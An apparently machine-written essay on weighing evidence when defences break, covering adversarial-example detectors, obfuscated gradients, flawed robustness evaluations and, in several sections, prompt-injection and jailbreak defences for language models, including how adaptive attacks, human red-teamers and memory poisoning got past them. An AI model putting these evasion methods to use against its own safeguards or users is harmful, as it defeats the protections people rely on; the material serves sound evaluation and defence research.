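Now suppose ten teams build ten different algorithms on the same assumption, and attackers break all ten. If the algorithms' faults are independent, each break is a fresh piece of evidence about the assumption. When the assumption is true, a break has probability $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.95 = 0.41$. When it is false, the figure is 0.95. Each break therefore multiplies the odds on the assumption by $0.41/0.95$, and after $n$ of them

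$$\frac{P(B \mid n \text{ breaks})}{P(\neg B \mid n \text{ breaks})} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\left(\frac{0.41}{0.95}\right)^{n}.$$

The probability that the assumption is true is 0.30 after two breaks, 0.16 after three, 0.03 after five and about 0.0005 after ten. One break lowers the probability that the broken algorithm is sound from 0.60 to 0.34. After ten breaks, that probability is back at 0.60 for each algorithm, because the false assumption now explains all ten failures without any faults in the algorithms.

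This changes completely if the ten algorithms share one mistake. They might all be oddness filters that average the score over the whole message, or products built on the same faulty library. Then either all ten are sound or none is. Ten breaks only rule out the case where the assumption holds and the algorithms are sound, which one break had nearly done already. The probability that the assumption holds is 0.48 after ten breaks, compared with 0.50 after one, and the probability that the algorithm is sound is 0.31, compared with 0.34.

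These are the figures for a pair of hypotheses that the evidence refutes outright, where the general formula is

$$P(B \mid \neg(B \wedge S)) = P(B)\,\frac{1-P(S)}{1-P(B)\,P(S)}.$$

The philosopher Michael Strevens has defended this formula as the right way to divide blame between two hypotheses when the evidence bears on each only by showing that they are not both true. Under the formula, the hypothesis that was more probable to begin with gets less of the blame.

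In practice nobody is certain whether ten algorithms have separate faults. If there is a 10% chance that all ten share a mistake, and a 90% chance that their faults are independent, then after ten breaks the probability that the assumption is true is still about 0.09. That is over 160 times the 0.0005 that full independence gives. If nine algorithms break and one withstands an equally good attack, the probability is 0.014, so one survivor offsets nearly three breaks. Someone who hears that attackers have broken ten defences should therefore ask how many they attacked.

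### Where the starting figures come from

All of this depends on invented numbers, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether such calculations solve Duhem's problem or only redescribe it. The standard example comes from Jon Dorling. Astronomers had observed that the moon was speeding up slightly, and Laplace derived the effect from Newton's theory. In the mid-19th century, Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the observations then contradicted the theory. Almost everyone kept Newton's theory and instead gave up the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too small to matter. This was an auxiliary hypothesis, meaning one needed for the prediction but not itself under test.

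Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.6. After the failed prediction, the theory stood at 0.897 and the auxiliary at 0.003. The theory held up mainly because its serious rivals couldn't explain the moon's motion either. Dorling put the share of rival theories that could at about 2%, so giving up Newton's theory would hardly have helped, whereas tidal friction explained the observation easily. The theory's higher prior mattered less, as Dorling (1982) shows in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, the theory still falls only to 0.56, and the auxiliary drops to 0.07.

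For a broken defence, this means looking at how the attack worked as well as whether it did. In the worked example, a break was equally likely whichever condition failed, so the split of blame depended on the starting probabilities. The invented oddness filter from the start might assume that 49 attacks in 50 look odd, where the alternative is that all of them can pass for ordinary messages. Suppose the attack that got through was a polite short story. A story would get past the filter however well the algorithm scored oddness, so the break is no evidence against the algorithm, and the probability that it is sound stays at 0.60. But a story was fifty times as likely if the assumption was false, so the probability that the assumption is true falls from 0.70 to 0.04. A team that knew only that attacks had succeeded would need five independent breaks to bring that probability so low.

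(The factor of fifty applies to an attacker who wasn't looking for exceptions. An adaptive attacker would go straight for the one attack in fifty that reads like prose, so finding it is weak evidence about attacks on average. It is very strong evidence against the claim that a determined attacker won't find one.)

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo criticises this approach in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996). She points out that swapping the figures for the theory and the auxiliary in Dorling's calculation puts the blame on Newton's theory instead. Given suitable inputs, the calculation can reproduce whatever verdict scientists reached, but it doesn't show that the verdict was right. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who defend the approach, took its success with historical cases as a sign that the Bayesian model is essentially correct. Mayo replies that being able to retell an episode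 in Bayesian terms is no such sign. Even John Earman, who finds the representation illuminating, calls it a heavily qualified success.

Mayo also thinks that 0.003 is the wrong sort of answer. The moon's motion didn't yet justify blaming Newton's theory, because nobody had ruled out the tides. Blaming the tides would have required positive evidence that they caused the discrepancy. She proposes testing each auxiliary separately, by methods that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the main theory. When one set of photographs from the 1919 solar eclipse disagreed with Einstein's prediction, Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. He was known to favour Einstein, which made his opponents more suspicious, but a technical analysis of the data settled the question by showing that the mirror was at fault. In a later article, Mayo describes this as splitting off the test of the auxiliary from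 the appraisal of the theory.

Her objection is right about a single break. Swapping the 0.7 and the 0.6 in the worked example reverses the verdict, leaving the algorithm at 0.50 and the assumption at 0.34. A team that reports such figures after one break is mostly reporting what it already believed. The objection is much weaker after ten independent breaks. Someone whose confidence in the assumption began at 0.95 would end at 0.004, and someone who began at 0.99 would end at 0.02, so their initial disagreement would nearly disappear. But if the ten breaks share a mistake, the person who began at 0.95 would end at 0.88, and the two would still disagree. After ten breaks, therefore, the main question is whether the faults were independent. People can investigate that with the kind of separate tests Mayo recommends, without having to settle anyone's prior beliefs.

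### Ten detectors of adversarial examples

By 2017, attempts to make image classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven recent papers and broke them all. All ten relied on the premise that adversarial examples differ intrinsically from natural images, so that a detector could find traces of the tampering.

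The detectors used four methods to find the trace. Three trained a neural network to recognise it. Another three used principal component analysis, which re-describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the dataset to those that vary least. Two compared the statistical distributions of natural and adversarial images. The last two altered the image or the network slightly, on the theory that this might change the label of an adversarial image but not of a natural one.

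Carlini and Wagner attacked detectors under three threat models. The oblivious attacker doesn't know there is a detector. The white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its trained parameters. The black-box attacker knows how the defender built the detector but has to train a copy on different data, attack the copy, and hope that the results carry over. They also set a demanding standard for success. An attack had to make the detector no better than chance, so that even a defender who accepted false alarms on half of all natural images would catch only half of the adversarial ones.

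All ten detectors failed against the white-box attacker, and Carlini and Wagner report that the black-box attacker could beat them too. The table gives the extra distortion, which is how much more an attacker had to change an image than on an undefended network. MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 is a harder set of small colour photographs.

| What the detector relied on | Extra distortion, MNIST | Extra distortion, CIFAR-10 |
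|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 10% | 8% |
| A second network that reads the image | 11% | 24% |
| A second network that reads the classifier's inner layers | not tested | 34% |
| Heavy use of the low-variance patterns | 0% | 0% |
| Limiting the classifier to the high-variance patterns | 0% | 0% |
| Patterns in the classifier's inner layers | 0% | 0% |
| A statistical test on whole sets of images | 0% | 0% |
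| Low density among the network's internal representations | 85% | 0% |
| Disagreement when random neurons are switched off | 85% | 95% |
| Blurring the image | 0% | 0% |

Even the largest increases in the distortion needed for an attack added little protection. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier fails at such tiny distortions that nearly doubling them often leaves an image that looks the same as the original. The density detector on MNIST did better, since people could begin to notice the changes needed to evade it.

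The detector that looked for low-variance patterns worked well on MNIST against an oblivious attacker, and Carlini and Wagner traced its success to how the dataset was made. MNIST's makers centred each digit in a slightly larger frame, so the pixels around the border are almost always zero. The top two rows are entirely zero in 99.9% of images. The last 74 of the 784 patterns describe almost nothing except those border pixels, which existing attacks happened to change, so the detector was in effect checking whether the border had been altered. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images. Even on MNIST, an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the low-variance patterns unchanged.

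The density detector was based on the assumption that adversarial examples land in sparse regions of the network's last hidden layer, far from the natural images with the same label. This held on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarial example had a higher density score than the image it came from in 80% of cases. Because the detector flags low scores, changing the threshold couldn't fix this. Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why the two datasets differ so much.

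Other differences were specific to particular attacks. The statistical test could distinguish sets of 50 images when they came from older, cruder attacks. On CIFAR-10, it could not detect Carlini and Wagner's own attack, which makes smaller changes, even with sets of 10,000. A network that took the classifier's inner layers as input caught 99% of the crude attacks. When Carlini and Wagner retrained it on their stronger attack, the best version they could produce caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of natural images, even though the attacker was not trying to evade it. The first lesson in their slides for a talk on this work is that researchers should separate the artefacts of one attack from the intrinsic properties of adversarial examples.

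The calculation above puts the probability of the shared premise at 0.0005 after ten breaks, but it assumes the ten defences had independent faults, and they clearly didn't. The extra class and the second network that reads the image are nearly the same idea, and Carlini and Wagner find it unsurprising that the two performed almost identically. All three trained detectors are also open to the same attack. A detector that is itself a neural network has gradients, so an attacker can combine it with the classifier and search for an image that fools both. If we treat each of the four families as one algorithm with one shared fault, the probability is about 0.06. I trust that figure more than 0.0005, though both depend on the made-up inputs.

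The count could also easily have been nine. Against the detector that switches off random neurons, Carlini and Wagner first tried the method that had beaten the trained detectors, and it rarely found a working image. The search had poor gradients to follow because of the combined function, a common problem that later research named obfuscated gradients. They then wrote a new objective for finding an image misclassified under many random settings at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. A less persistent team would have recorded the detector as a survivor, and one survivor, as we saw, offsets nearly three breaks.

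The inspections are better evidence than the count because they test the assumptions directly. An adversarial example that leaves the low-variance patterns untouched refutes the claim that adversarial examples must use them, however good the detector's algorithm is. But each inspection refutes a claim about only one specific difference. All ten detectors share the much vaguer premise that some usable difference exists, which could be one that nobody has thought of. Ten failures make this premise less plausible but don't rule it out, and Carlini and Wagner conclude only that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than people had thought. Stronger conclusions need a different kind of argument, such as a later proof that links the difficulty of detecting adversarial examples to the difficulty of classifying them correctly.

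### Twelve defences with different premises

The 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues broke 12 language-model defences. It differs from the experiment on the ten detectors in more than size because, unlike the detectors, the 12 defences don't share a premise.

Three of the twelve defences work by wording the prompt carefully. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching assume that injections distract the model from the user's task, while RPO uses an automated search to find text that stops jailbreaks. Three others, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on known attacks and assume that the training will carry over to new ones. Four are filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor), which assume that malicious text is recognisable. The remaining two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel has a model repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and assumes that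 an injection will make it fail. MELON runs the model a second time on a dummy task and assumes that an injection will trigger the same actions in both runs.

Someone could break Data Sentinel without learning anything about whether training on known attacks generalises. So the evidence from the twelve breaks can't all be multiplied together, as it was for the ten in the calculation. The breaks form four separate series, one for each kind of premise, and some series contain fewer independent breaks than they appear to. Three of the four filters are the same kind of small language model, fine-tuned on similar mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks. If the four filters share one fault, their four breaks leave the probability that malicious text is recognisable at 0.48, hardly lower than after one break.

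For the filters too, the content of the successful attacks is more informative than their number. Nasr and colleagues report that many of the successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful and made no visible attempt to override the user. A filter that reads such a text out of context could catch it only by also flagging a lot of innocent text, which counts against the filters' premise. The attack on Data Sentinel shows that an injection doesn't have to disturb the hidden key. It redefined the terms of the user's task instead, and the model carried out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

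The designers of all twelve defences had tested them in a similar way. Most had reported near-zero attack success rates, based on fixed collections of old attacks or general-purpose automated attacks that nobody had adapted to the defence. If passing such a test gave a defence even a 50% chance of withstanding a determined attacker, the probability of all twelve failing would be 1 in 4,096. The twelve weren't a random sample, since Nasr and colleagues chose them to cover a range of techniques, but their failures are still far stronger evidence against the tests than against any one behavioural assumption. Nasr and colleagues draw the same conclusion and criticise the evaluation process.

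Their results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks for AI agents, show what was wrong with one such test. The table compares the success rates of the benchmark's fixed attack and their automated search, which could make up to 800 attempts per task, on two models from 2025.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
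| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded against any of the defences or against the bare model. A designer who tested a defence there with the fixed attack would have measured a perfect score, but the model would have scored the same without the defence. The search succeeded on 75% of tasks against the same bare model, so a better test could have found many working attacks.

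The table also shows that "broken" covers a range of outcomes. Spotlighting made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search typically needed 14 attempts to find a working attack, against 13 with no defence. PIGuard held the search's success rate on that model to 71%, the lowest figure in that column, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor each lowered the search's success rate by roughly 20 to 30 points. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates too, which seems likely to me, but they didn't test this.

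Human attackers did better than the search in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both humans and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The participants weren't told whether they faced a defence, so a designer can't dismiss these breaks by saying that real attackers would have less inside knowledge.

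Nasr and colleagues deliberately left out one kind of defence against prompt injection, so their twelve breaks don't show that every such defence fails. In a plan-then-execute defence, such as CaMeL, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text. An injection in that text can't add an action to the plan, so the attack would have been bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Plan-then-execute defences work only for tasks that an agent can plan in advance, which makes the agent much less useful. But they don't assume that malicious text is recognisable or that training on old attacks generalises, so the twelve breaks are hardly evidence against them.

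## Ruling out faults in the code and in the test

The calculations about ten breaks depended on two assumptions, that each reported break was real and that each surviving defence had faced an attack capable of beating it. If either assumption is wrong, the result is not evidence about the behavioural assumption, so an engineer should check the code and the test first.

Attack code can contain mistakes too. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reported breaking an image classifier that combines predictions from several noisy versions of a picture at different resolutions. Fort (2025), one of the defence's designers, replied in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack code let changes exceed the agreed limit of 8/255 per pixel. An image that exceeds the limit is outside the threat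 model and doesn't count as a break, but the bug isn't evidence that the defence is strong. Somebody has to rerun the attack within the limit to find out whether the defence holds.

A successful attack therefore needs a check that it followed the rules. A failed attack needs a different check, because either no attack works within the threat model or the search missed one that does.

### Defences that hide the gradient

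Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient. The attacker calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error, shifts every pixel slightly to increase that error, and repeats this up to thousands of times. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that a defence can make this calculation useless without making the classifier any harder to fool. They called this effect obfuscated gradients. One of the ten detectors of 2017 had nearly withstood attack because of it.

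Obfuscated gradients take three forms. One is a shattered gradient, which occurs when some step of the defence has no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the attacker wrongly calculates that the pixel doesn't matter.

The remedy is a substitute gradient. The attacker runs the real defence to get the classifier's output, but replaces the awkward step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Suppose the defence cleans an image with a function $g$ and passes the result to a classifier $f$. Cleaning barely changes the image, so $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can calculate the gradient as if $g$ did nothing:

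$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

When an attack uses the approximation only to compute the gradient, each step goes in a slightly wrong direction, so the attack often needs more steps, but it still succeeds. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack worked far less well, or not at all, when they also used the approximation to compute the output.

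Gradients are stochastic if the defence makes random choices, such as resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient calculated for one choice may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average over many choices $t$, because the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))].$$

One defence randomly resizes and pads images. Its designers had considered an attack over many of these random choices computationally impossible, but averaging over the choices made it practical, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

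Finally, gradients vanish or explode if the defence passes the image through a very long chain of computations. The attacker can again use a substitute, or avoid calculating a gradient through the chain by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The defences' designers claimed that all nine could withstand attackers with full access to the classifier, but none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks beat six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, 45% of the time. The table lists the cases that have figures for accuracy under attack both before and after the new attacks.

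| Defence | What hid the gradient | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | A step without a slope | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | A step without a slope | 80% | 30% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the image | Steps without a slope, randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
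| PixelDefend | A long chain of computations | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that didn't hide their gradients both used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples until it labels them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below what the designers had claimed, and the better of the two still got 47% of images right under attack. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy to 30%. The combination's designers had trained and tested it with an attack that the encoding hampered, so the classifier never learned to resist a stronger attack and the test didn't reveal the weakness.

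Thermometer encoding also shows how a faulty test can seem to support a behavioural assumption. Its designers hypothesised that adversarial examples exist because neural networks respond largely linearly to their inputs, and they meant the encoding to break that linearity. An accuracy of 50% under attack looked like evidence for the hypothesis. Under a working attack, the encoded network did no better than an ordinary one. This removes the evidence but doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the encoding may have failed to make the network less linear.

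In the designers' own results, adversarial examples made for a different network cut the accuracy of the combined defence to 67%, while the attack with full access left it at 80%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows more should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues list others: a single large step beats many small ones, random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, or a larger limit on changes doesn't help the attacker. The clearest sign is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on changes, since the attacker could then replace the image with a picture of something else.

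### Thirteen defences tested against adaptive attacks

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed such tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Their attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried.

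Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that beat an earlier defence without fitting it to their own. Others had given the attack the wrong quantity to maximise. An attack can't directly maximise whether the classifier is wrong, so it maximises a numerical score, called a loss function, that should rise as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. If the score doesn't track success well, the attack can fail even after finding the highest possible value. In five of the thirteen cases, part of the lesson was to choose a score that does. In seven cases, part of the lesson was to attack the whole defence, or something close to it, instead of leaving a component out.

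Tramèr and colleagues tried to avoid duplicates by leaving out any defence they expected to fail in the same situations as another, but they later found that some of the thirteen could fail in similar ways. As with the ten detectors, the thirteen breaks are therefore fewer than thirteen independent pieces of evidence. Tramèr and colleagues also say they aren't claiming that the underlying ideas have no merit. They were criticising how the defences were tested, and some version of an idea might still help.

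One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, is harder to classify. In each layer of the network it keeps only the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image can change the output abruptly. Its designers intended this to spoil the gradient. In most defences a hidden gradient is an accident that distorts the test, but this defence relies on the assumption that attackers need a usable gradient. That assumption is false, because attacks that average over noise or use no gradient can succeed.

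Researchers continued to criticise how defences were tested after the thirteen were broken. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, counted more than 30 published defences broken by then and asked why leading conferences still accepted papers with errors that published guidance had long described. Boytsov (2025) built a randomised group of classifiers that scored 90.8% under AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues (2025) also criticised how language-model defences were tested.

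Language models can now automate some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues thought impossible because each defence needs its own attack. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of a set of real research defences by itself, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%. Both broke over 70% of simpler defences resembling security exercises, so much of the difficulty seems to come from working with real research code.

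### Symptoms of a failed attack

An engineer can look for these faults by monitoring the attack while it runs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six ways a gradient attack can fail, each with a sign that software can detect.

| What went wrong | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | It is zero, or calculating it returns an error | Use a substitute gradient |
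| The gradient is mostly noise | The loss varies by 10% or more under tiny random changes to the image | Average over many samples |
| The attack discards a success | An earlier step fooled the classifier but the last one didn't | Return the best step |
| The attack stops too early | The loss is still improving in the last ten steps | Take more steps, or larger ones |
| The attack targets a simplified copy of the defence | It fools the copy but not the defence | Attack every component |
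| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on changes | Change the loss function |

Pintor and colleagues found a coding error in the four most widely used Python libraries for making adversarial examples. The libraries' version of a standard attack returned the image from its last step even if an earlier image had fooled the classifier, so it could discard a successful adversarial image. In the original test of k-Winners-Take-All, this happened on 23% of images. An error in a shared library can make many unrelated defences look stronger at once, so their apparent successes aren't independent.

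Accuracy under attack fell sharply after the repairs. Defensive distillation, the training method whose inflated internal scores made an early attack fail, went from 95% to 1%. A defence that combines several different networks went from 48% to zero once the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 10. k-Winners-Take-All fell from 67% to 9%, and its true accuracy may be lower still, because two of the signs were still present afterwards.

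Pintor and colleagues also ran the checks on two sound tests, one of an undefended classifier and one of a classifier with adversarial training. None of the six signs appeared, and accuracy under attack was 0% for the first classifier and 48% for the second. The checks therefore do not flag every test, which would make them useless. The absence of all six signs rules out six known faults, but a better attack may still exist.

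### Planting an adversarial example

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) test the attacks that designers use on their own defences. They alter the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it.

To test an attack, Zimmermann and colleagues generate two groups of random variations on each test image, one well inside the permitted limit $\epsilon$ and the other exactly on it. They keep all of the classifier's layers except the last, and train a new last layer to label the original image and the inner group 0, and the outer group 1. If the new layer labels them all correctly, every image in the outer group is a known adversarial example, since it is within the limit and gets a different label from the original. The attack's score is the share of test images for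 which it finds any adversarial example. They require a score of at least 0.95. They also try about as many random guesses as the attack makes queries, because a test that random guessing can pass is too easy.

The score shows how much a failed attack is worth as evidence. Let $r$ be the prior probability that no adversarial example exists near an image, and $s$ the chance that the attack finds one if it does exist. After the attack fails,

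$$P(\text{none exists} \mid \text{attack failed}) = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)(1-s)}.$$

If $r$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.99, the failure raises the probability to 99%. If $s$ is 0.04, the probability rises only to 51%, so the experiment was hardly worth running. The planted examples give only an estimate of $s$, because real examples may be easier or harder to find.

An attack on one published defence scored 0.04. Zimmermann and colleagues read the attack's code and found that it left the network's batch-normalisation statistics unfrozen. The network uses these averages to rescale its internal values, and they kept changing while the attack ran, which altered the classifier. Freezing them and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0. The corrected attack cut the accuracy of the defence, which nobody had broken before, from 60% to at most 1%.

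Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original attacks on thirteen published defences, several of which were also among the thirteen of 2020, and eleven of the attacks failed. Three of the eleven were attacks on defences with detectors, for which they used two versions of the test, one with planted examples that the detector misses and the other with planted examples that it catches. An attack has to find both kinds, which it can't reliably do without taking the detector into account. In one of the three cases, the designers had attacked only the classifier, and their attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

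The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one. If the classifier had made a mistake, the attack sometimes corrected it. A planted example can't reveal this error because the altered classifier always starts with the right label. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was easy enough for even a weak attack to pass.

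Failing the test doesn't show that a defence is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues compare it to finding a mistake on one line of a proof, which leaves the theorem unproved but possibly true. An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence, as four of the improved attacks did with scores below 0.95.

### SABRE, one line at a time

SABRE's apparent strength as a defence came from a bug in its evaluation code, but readers could have noticed warning signs in the published results without seeing any code. SABRE's designers reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini points out that this is impossible. An attacker with that much freedom can turn any picture into the same uniform grey square, and no classifier can recognise ten digits from identical squares more than 10% of the time.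 The designers also reported higher accuracy under attack (94%) than without one (83%).

They replied that SABRE removes noise from its inputs, and that this had raised the accuracy. Carlini answered that leaving every image unchanged would then have been a stronger attack than the one they used. Their explanation might account for the higher accuracy, but the test is still unsound because its attack was too weak.

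The bug was that the evaluation code used a substitute gradient where the real one was usable. A wrapper around SABRE's image-processing step replaced the step's gradient with an approximation, a technique meant for obfuscated gradients. When Carlini removed the wrapper, the attack followed the real gradient and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

SABRE's designers then said that they had released incomplete code, and supplied a version with an extra component that rounds the pixel values. They said the component wasn't fundamental to the method and that they had left it out of the paper for lack of space. Carlini objects that the two claims can't both hold, because if the defence fails without the component, the paper needed to describe it. The new version had the opposite bug: rounding does need a substitute gradient, and the code didn't provide one. Adding it, again by changing one line, broke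 the defence a second time.

The designers replied that this fix was incomplete too and needed adjusting for CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs. About nine weeks after learning of the second break, they sent a version that differed from the previous one by some 300 lines. Carlini broke that version as well, disabling one of its lines during the attack.

The first correction turned an apparent success into a real break, so we still have to ask whether the assumption, the algorithm or the code is at fault. The later versions make that harder to answer because each changed the algorithm after the attack. A designer who may add an undocumented component after every break can protect any assumption indefinitely. Athalye and colleagues had already suggested that once somebody modifies a defence, only an attack designed for the new version counts as adaptive.

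### Whose refusals?

In tests of language models, the model may also resist an attack without any help from the defence, as the results on GPT-5 Mini already showed. A common defence is a guard, a separate classifier that reads each request and blocks it if it looks harmful. When a request fails, people tend to credit the guard. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, worked out how much the guard contributes to these failures.

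The method takes little work. When a guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the request never reaches the model. The evaluator can therefore count the guard's blocks by searching the stored responses for that exact message, then use an automated judge to count the model's own refusals among the rest. The guard's share is its blocks divided by the total of blocks and model refusals. The table shows results for the guard WildGuard in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests in each test.

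| What the guard received | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

Only the first two situations can happen to a working system. In the third, the evaluator gave the guard the plain request that the attacker had disguised, which a real defender never has. Attack success then fell to 1%, compared with 25–48% when the guard was given what the attacker sent. A designer who ran only this test would conclude that the guard can recognise disguised requests, even though the test included none.

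The share describes whether the guard or the model refused, not how much harm the guard prevented, because the guard may block requests that the model would have refused anyway. To measure the harm prevented, an evaluator has to compare the system with and without the guard. The guard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 points when it read the disguised requests, but by an apparent 38 to 59 points when it read the plain requests.

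The image results are the clearest example of a fault that looks like a false assumption. Zhang, Guan and colleagues sent the same 100 harmful requests first as text and then as undisguised pictures of the text. Two text-only guards blocked 100 and 81 of the written requests, and none of the pictures. No image had reached the guards, which read only the placeholder text. They gave the same answer to all 300 pictures, including 100 of innocent requests and another 100 of innocent requests chosen to look suspicious. Their failure to block the harmful pictures therefore doesn't show that harmful requests become unrecognisable in images, or that the guards need more training.

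Retraining the text-only guards would achieve nothing, because they cannot read images. A guard that could read images blocked 99 of the 100 pictures. On a model that answered many of these requests, it cut attack success from 60% to 2%, while the text-only guards left it at about 60%. On another model, the usual summary, which counts all refusals together, would have hidden the fault almost entirely. It would have shown 100 refusals out of 100 with the image-reading guard and 91 with one of the text-only guards. The image-reading guard produced 99 of its 100 refusals, but all 91 of the others came from the model itself.

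An evaluator can also give a defence the plain request by accident. ECSO, a defence for models that accept images, checks the model's answer when a request comes with an image and may write a new one from a caption. On one commercial model, attack success for requests without an image was 68% with ECSO and 69% without it. Adding an irrelevant picture cut the rate to 5%, because the picture triggered ECSO's extra steps and the test code gave those steps the plain request instead of the disguised one. When the steps received the disguised request, the reduction shrank from 63 points to 3, too small to distinguish from chance.

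Zhang, Guan and colleagues had predicted that ECSO's harm check was responsible, but a test of each step proved them wrong. Giving the plain request to the harm check alone made no significant difference. Most of the effect came from the step that writes the new answer, which now received an ordinary harmful request that the model could refuse. They traced the error to code that stores each request in a single field and so cannot separate what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. A faithful copy of the code would reproduce the error. Their audit of other published test code found similar hazards but no other result that the error had inflated.

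Some defences pass this check. SemanticSmooth rewords the incoming request several times and votes on the answers. It cut the success rate of one disguise from 57% to 2% whichever version of the request its internal judge received, because the protection came from the rewording.

### Running the wrong system

A test can also measure the wrong system because of an unnoticed setting. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text that an AI agent stores and later recalls as fact. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured how much defences against memory poisoning reduce the agent's accuracy in ordinary conversations, with no attacks included. An earlier version had reported that one defence, which asks a language model whether each recalled memory is trustworthy, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points.

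That version stated that the defence ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the same model as the agent. However, GPT-4o mini had produced both the defence's verdicts and the defended agent's answers in that test, while the undefended agent used Gemini. No call failed and every number looked plausible. Bhowmik then ran GPT-4o mini without the defence and found that changing the model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. Neither the 2.9 points nor the remaining 1.5 could be distinguished from zero on its own. With the same model throughout, accuracy was 0.6 points higher with the defence, also within the margin of error.

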